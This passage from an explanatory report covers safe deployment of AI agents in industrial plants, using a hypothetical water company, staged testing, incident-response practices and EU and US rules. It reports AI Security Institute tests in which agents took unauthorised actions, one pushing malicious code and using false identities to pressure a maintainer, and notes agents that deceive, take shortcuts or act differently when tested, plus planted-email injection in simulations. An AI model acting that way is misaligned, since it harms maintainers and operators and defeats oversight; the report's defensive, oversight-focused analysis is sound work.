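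Two days is a long time to run the pumps by hand. As a rough estimate, suppose somebody has to visit each of the water company's six pumps every four hours, and each visit takes 40 minutes including the drive. One round takes four hours, so somebody has to be on the road day and night. Over 48 hours, that takes six eight-hour shifts from people who know how to set a pump by hand.

The water company should therefore keep its conventional automation when it adds the agent. If it then loses the agent, planners would go back to arranging inspections themselves, which the company could keep up for months.

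### Software that reboots live equipment

Software could contain an attack when people may be too slow, but in a plant the response can itself cause an outage. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes a program that learned to choose responses through trial and error in a simulation. The program contains no language model.

The test network was a replica made of software containers, with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two simulated water tanks. Every 30 seconds, the program received six counts of network packets. It could do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and gives it new credentials and a new network address. This can shut out an intruder but can also interrupt the process.

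The program learned to minimise its total penalty points. Each 30-second period with a tampered tank added 10 points, and a computer that an attacker had fully explored added 3.5. Resetting a computer added 2 points and resetting a tank's process added 3, so resetting everything added 12.

Because the program cannot see the attacker, it estimates from the traffic how likely each stage of an attack is. Against three types of attacker, the best version did nearly as well as a program that could see everything. The researchers tested it on the replica 20 times against each type, simulating 50 minutes of operation each time.

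The points determine how likely tampering must be before the program interrupts the plant. Le and Stadler also tested a simpler rule that multiplies the probability of tampering by its penalty, which is 10 points here. If the threshold for a tank is the 3-point penalty for a reset, the rule resets the tank once the probability passes 30%, because 0.3 × 10 = 3. When the probability is just above 30%, about seven in ten resets would interrupt a healthy process. That may be reasonable for a tank that can restart in a minute. For a pump that supplies a hospital, a reset might deserve 8 points, which would raise the threshold to 80%. The right penalty for a reset may also change with the time of day and the level in the tank.

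Le and Stadler leave operational safety to future work, and their model assumes that a reset takes effect immediately. They did not study whether the program works on other networks or against other attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the program's estimates rely on a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real defender would not have.

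She suggests that plants could use the probability estimates without the automatic resets. The water company's operators could see an estimate that the pump gateway is 35% likely to be compromised, check whether the tank holds enough water for the restart, and then decide whether to reset the gateway. Resetting an office computer is less risky, so the company could let software do that automatically.

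### The October 2026 practices

The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16 cover an incident from start to finish, in five stages. The right-hand column below adds what the water company could do.

| Stage | What the agencies recommend | At the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit access, define how severe an incident is, run drills, open a channel for outside reports | Practise a day without the agent |
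| Detect | Monitor the model, its software, the computer and the network, and keep agents away from the monitors | Compare the gateway's log with the purchasing system's |
| Respond | Preserve evidence, stop affected and similar agents, revoke credentials | Follow the five steps for stopping the writing agent |
| Recover | Rebuild from verified copies and record the remaining risk | Reinstall the agent from an approved copy |
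| Report | Tell affected parties, meet legal duties, share lessons | Tell crews and customers whose inspections moved |

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, not for the water company. They say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The Vanguard USA reports that CISA singles out "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". Some of the advice therefore doesn't fit a company that rents a model over the internet. Such a company can't preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and may never see its full reasoning text.

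"Near miss" fits better. The agencies define it as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. If the preview stops the agent from moving 374 inspections, the company has still learned that its agent can drop a district from a request, and it should record that as carefully as an actual error.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) makes a sharper criticism, that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes is chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells incident response services, and so has a commercial interest in this argument. The guidance does ask operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were only a stepping stone, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. But victims get this help only if the operator notices the incident and chooses to follow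 the guidance, which is voluntary, and it can come late, as when Services Australia waited almost 12 weeks for OpenAI's email.

Until then, the victim cannot stop the agent or read its reasoning, and may not know that an agent is involved. In July tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm. The tests allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 does not estimate the rate for ordinary products. The article proposes a common record of such near misses so that organisations can compare their experiences.

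Guidance for ordinary businesses may follow. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that cause harm.

For now, the water company has to use its own records and controls to prepare for other people's agents. Suppose a supplier's agent logs in to the company's ordering portal and cancels another supplier's delivery. The portal should have checked who owned the order. If it didn't, the portal's log is the only evidence the company controls, so the log has to record which account sent the request and exactly what it contained. The company can then block that account, restore the order if the other supplier hasn't yet acted on the cancellation, and phone both suppliers. It also needs an address for incident reports that somebody reads every day, in case the agent's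 owner notices the mistake first.

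## What tests and rules come before live write access?

Before the water company's agent can change live systems, the company needs evidence that the agent does its job and that the limits on it work. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend expanding an agent's access in phases and revoking it after failures. Honeywell's Russ Ford, in BizTech Magazine, wants agents to be shown to work on digital twins and training simulators first. Neither source sets a pass mark, so the company has to choose its own.

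### Six stages of release

| Stage | Evidence needed to advance | Event that sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay of past data | Planners accept or can explain every difference from what they did last year | It tries a call outside its task: back to design |
| 2. Simulation | No broken limits during staged faults and attacks | A planted email changes an action: back to stage 1 |
| 3. Real controllers on a test bench | The gateway blocks every forbidden value, and the controller holds its target when a link fails | A forbidden value reaches the controller: fix the gateway and repeat the stage |
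| 4. Recommendations alongside operators | 3,000 suggestions without a serious error | A suggestion would have caused serious harm: back to stage 2, with that case added |
| 5. Narrow writes | Three months without a harmful write, and one practised repair | A harmful write, or a change missing from the gateway's log: back to stage 4 |
| 6. Wider rights | The new right has passed stages 1 to 5 | The same events as in stage 5: the agent loses its newest right |

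A new model, prompt or tool sends the agent back to stage 1 from anywhere.

In a replay, the agent receives last year's emails, work orders and sensor readings, and its tools record the actions it attempts without carrying them out. The company can run thousands of cases overnight, but the agent's actions don't change the recorded readings. Suppose a planner lowered the pressure at pump 4 last March and the vibration fell. If the agent leaves the pressure alone in the replay, the recorded vibration still falls, so its decision looks fine.

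A simulation of the pipes and pumps responds to the agent's actions, and engineers can add a stuck sensor, a closed valve or a hostile email. They should run each scenario once with the gateway active, to check that the whole system stays within its limits, and once with the gateway only logging, to count how often the agent would exceed those limits on its own. An agent that needs the gateway every day to stay within limits isn't ready for live write access, even if nothing breaks.

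For the test bench, the company connects the real gateway to a spare PLC with the same firmware as the one at the pump, and a computer simulates the pump. This can reveal errors between the gateway and the controller. For example, if the controller stores 4.6 bar as 460, but the gateway approves 4.6 bar and then sends 46, the controller sets 0.46 bar. Engineers also unplug cables in the middle of a write and restart the gateway to see what the controller does.

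In stage 4, the agent reads live data and planners make all the changes. For a sample of cases, the planners should record their own decision before they see the agent's, because otherwise they may just agree with it. The sample also shows how often planners make mistakes, which the company needs to know before it can judge whether the agent is better or worse than they are.

The first live writes might cover delivery dates for one supplier, or requests for one pump with both approvals in place. If the agent fails, the authorisation server removes its write permission, which doesn't require the agent's cooperation. The agent gets further permissions one at a time, because handling delivery dates well is little evidence that it can handle pump pressures.

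### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose each write independently goes wrong with probability p. The chance that n writes all go right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At 1,000 writes a day, that rate would mean about one failure a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to show that.

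The water company's agents make about 100 writes a day, or 3,000 a month. A month without a failure is still consistent with a failure rate of one every ten days. Only four of the daily writes are pump requests, so those would take 750 days to reach 3,000. As a rule of thumb, a company that wants 95% confidence in less than one failure a year needs three years of normal use without a failure. Simulation can supply the trials faster, provided the simulated cases resemble the real ones.

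One failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%. Strictly speaking, the count starts again once the company fixes the cause, because the repaired agent is a different agent and the other 2,999 results came from the old one.

### When the bound doesn't hold

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that live use will resemble them. A company can break the first assumption by accident. If its 3,000 trials are 150 cases, each worded 20 ways, and all versions of a case pass or fail together, it has only 150 independent trials and a bound of 2%.

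Attackers deliberately violate the second assumption by searching for one email that works. The bound only describes an average over emails like the tested ones.

A model update also invalidates the count. The company can keep using one version of a cloud model until the supplier retires it. It can then repeat the replays overnight, but it needs another month to repeat the live recommendations.

Rare plant states may never come up during a trial. If a combination such as a closed main during a heatwave occurs on one day in 500, a 90-day trial has about an 84% chance (0.998⁹⁰) of missing it. Engineers therefore have to think of such states and create them in the simulation.

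ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that the agent may also behave differently because it is being tested, and that small changes in wording can alter a test's result. They say such weaknesses can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They suggest varying the test conditions, including the timing and whether other agents are present. They also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, which doesn't require a failure rate. Engineers start from the losses they want to prevent and work out which commands could cause them if given wrongly, too late or not at all.

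### Testing the limit by itself

A limit in ordinary code is much easier to test. Suppose each pump's controller keeps its pressure target in one 16-bit Modbus register, which can hold 65,536 values. Six pumps then have 393,216 possible commands. At 1,000 a second, the company can try them all on the gateway in under seven minutes and confirm that only values between 4.0 and 5.2 bar get through. The result stays valid after a model update if nobody has changed the gateway.

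A limit on the size of a change depends on both the old and new values, so each pump has about 4.3 billion pairs to test. A program that calls the gateway's code directly, a million times a second, can test them all in about 72 minutes. Rules that depend on several pumps and on time soon have too many cases to try, so the company needs a model checker or a mathematical proof.

Such a test shows only that the code enforces the 5.2 bar limit. Inspectors still have to establish whether the main can withstand 5.2 bar, and network tests have to establish whether there is another route to the controller.

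### The five-country guidance

The May 2026 guidance from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) sorts the risks of agents into five categories. The table below pairs each category with advice from elsewhere in the guidance.

| Risk | What can go wrong | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more rights than its job needs, or somebody steals its identity | A unique identity, minimum rights, credentials that expire with the job |
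| Design and configuration | Old permission decisions stay in force, or agents share an environment | A check at every request, separate environments |
| Behaviour | The agent takes shortcuts, misreads its goal or deceives | Explicit prohibitions; stop and ask a person when uncertain |
| Structural | One component's error spreads through connected agents and tools | An approved list of tools, limits on computing resources |
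| Accountability | Nobody can tell which agent or decision caused the result | Logs that agents cannot edit, a named owner of the risk |

The agencies want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since dropping the task or automating it another way may be safer.

The document's strictest recommendation is that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It recommends putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards and test methods mature. It addresses office IT and refers readers who run industrial plants to the December 2025 OT guidance.

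The same document also explains how to control high-stakes actions by requiring approval from several agents and a person. An organisation that followed the strict recommendation exactly would have little use for that advice. In July, after the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses and giving agents more autonomy as assurance improves. On that reading, an organisation starts with low-risk work and may later go beyond it.

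### The suppliers' case for bounded autonomy

Ford would let an agent act on a plant if fixed engineering rules, equipment limits and approved procedures confine its actions. The tasks he proposes for agents include handling sensor malfunctions, responding to weather, and carrying out routine startups and shutdowns. He would keep people in charge of safety-critical decisions, emergencies, unfamiliar situations and any change to the operating envelope. He expects agents to reduce downtime and raise output, and suggests that plants also track shutdowns caused by human error. Honeywell sells industrial automation, so he has an interest in this argument.

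Operators have published much less. The best evidence comes from research facilities, such as the Korean drying plant and the accelerators that use Osprey, and none of these runs a public water supply. The researchers there reported on agent systems that they or their close colleagues had built, so they too had an interest in the outcome.

The two sides agree on much, including fixed limits, a gradual start and human approval for serious actions. They differ over what makes a task low-risk. Ford classes starting up a plant as routine because the plant has a well-understood procedure for it. But startups and shutdowns change many conditions at once, and the US Chemical Safety Board has warned that they carry a higher risk of accidents than steady operation. The agencies judge risk by an action's impact, likelihood and reversibility, and by those criteria a chemical plant's startup is hard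 to call low-risk.

Suppliers are right that limits reduce the danger. A request that can only set a main's pressure between 4.0 and 5.2 bar is much less dangerous than one that can set any pressure, and the company can verify that limit without trusting the model. People also enter wrong setpoints, so denying the agent write access doesn't remove that risk.

On present evidence, the agencies have the better case on how far to trust the agent itself. Nobody has published a failure rate for agents in ordinary plants, and a few months of trials can't show that serious errors are rare. It therefore makes sense to judge each permission by the worst result that the verified limits still allow, with the agent's record as a second condition. Letting an agent change a delivery date easily passes this test, while letting it change bank details unsupervised fails. Letting it send a pump request within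 tested limits and with human approval is defensible, although a strict reader of the guidance would disagree.

### Which rules are binding?

The five countries' guidance, NIST's identity tenets and the October incident practices are voluntary. The IEC 62443 standard binds a company only if a contract, regulator or law requires it. The rules in this table are law or have legal force.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Start |
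|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | Providers and users of AI safety components | December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, regulated products | Providers and users of high-risk AI in those products | August 2, 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers, importers and distributors of machines | January 20, 2027; AI requirements by August 2, 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers of hardware and software products | Reporting: September 11, 2026; most other duties: December 11, 2027 |
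| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large operators in listed sectors, including drinking water | October 2024, through national laws that were often late |
| America's Water Infrastructure Act | US community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people | In force |
| NERC CIP standards | Owners and operators of the US high-voltage grid | In force |
| TSA pipeline directives | US pipeline operators that the agency has notified | First issued in 2021, renewed since |
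| OSHA process safety standard | Private US employers with large amounts of listed chemicals | In force |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, set the current dates for the **AI Act**. High-risk systems under the Act include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers of these systems must manage risks, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and protect it against attack.

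The July law also rewrote the definition of a safety component. It now covers components that are meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as optimisation, automation or convenience doesn't count as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The water company's agent would be hard to classify under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a help page for the Act, lists an AI pressure sensor for drinking water as high-risk. It excludes an AI tool that predicts maintenance on gas pipelines, partly because independent safety systems keep working if the tool fails. By analogy, an agent that only schedules inspections is probably not high-risk. An agent that requests pump pressures is meant to reduce wear, but a wrong pressure could burst a main. If a tested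 limit and a relief valve protect the main whatever the agent requests, the company can better argue that the agent's failure endangers nobody.

That argument is uncertain, because the Commission's examples come from draft guidelines. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing from before the July law, says that under the draft a system falls into this category only if the government has designated its operator a "critical entity". The same agent could then be high-risk at one waterworks but not at another.

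Systems already on the market before the start date come under these rules only after a significant change to their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private company could therefore buy an agent in November 2027 and use it for years without coming under the rules. Replacing the agent's language model might end that exemption.

**The Machinery Regulation** covers new machines, such as a pump sold with its motor. It requires an independent assessment of safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning, and machines must stay within defined limits however their behaviour evolves, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). Machines must also collect evidence of every intervention in their safety-related software, including authorised ones (Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos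 desde la planta*). Some notices still give the start date as January 14, the date in the original text before it was corrected.

The July law moved the detailed AI requirements for machinery out of the AI Act, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write them into the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that AI safety components in machines have no equivalent AI-specific rules in the meantime. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the general health and safety requirements still apply.

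**The Cyber Resilience Act** covers products such as PLCs, gateways and industrial software. Manufacturers must already give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027, they must also design products securely and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

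**US rules** depend on the sector, and none of those in the table was written for language models. The water act requires a risk assessment that includes automated systems, but sets no technical standard for them. Water systems that serve up to 49,999 people had to certify their latest review by June 30, 2026, and their next deadline is in 2031. A company could therefore connect an agent to its pumps in 2027 and not face another federal review deadline for four years. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems, but withdrew the instruction that year after a court challenge.

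The power grid has stricter rules. NERC's standards require utilities to test certain changes to their most important control systems before the changes go live, a requirement much like the test bench stage. The pipeline directives require operators to separate IT from OT so that the pipeline can keep running if the office network is compromised.

OSHA's process safety standard could also apply to a private waterworks. Its threshold for chlorine is 1,500 pounds, and a common storage container holds 2,000. Before letting the agent adjust the chlorine equipment, the company would need a written procedure that covers the technical basis of the change, its effect on safety and who authorises it.

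### Who is responsible for what?

In the EU, a company's duties depend on what it does with the system. The table shows the usual split of duties for an agent that counts as high-risk.

| Party | Main legal duties | What the others need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Document the model for companies that build on it | Known weaknesses, warning before a model changes |
| Equipment vendor | Make machines safe and digital products secure | Equipment limits, security updates |
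| Integrator | Meet the provider's duties if it sells the agent under its own name | Test results, a list of every credential and connection |
| Operator | Follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight, keep logs, manage cyber risk | Plant limits, rare plant states, reports of failures |

A company can move into another row without intending to. Suppose the water company buys a general office agent and connects it to the pumps itself. If this gives the agent a high-risk purpose, the water company becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under a similar rule in machinery law, whoever substantially modifies a machine counts as its manufacturer, according to Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*.

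The original provider normally has to help the new one. The European Union's July law lists technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing as part of that help. But the original provider doesn't have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in a supplier's terms could therefore leave the water company with all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to meet them.

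A provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with the companies that supply its model, tools and components. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

The US rules above mostly bind the operator, so a US water company needs contracts to bind its model supplier and integrator. It could require the supplier to give 60 days' notice before retiring a model version, which leaves time for a month of live recommendations from the new one. It could require the integrator to repeat the replay and simulation stages after each update, at an agreed price. The contract should also name the person who can withdraw the agent's write permission at any hour.
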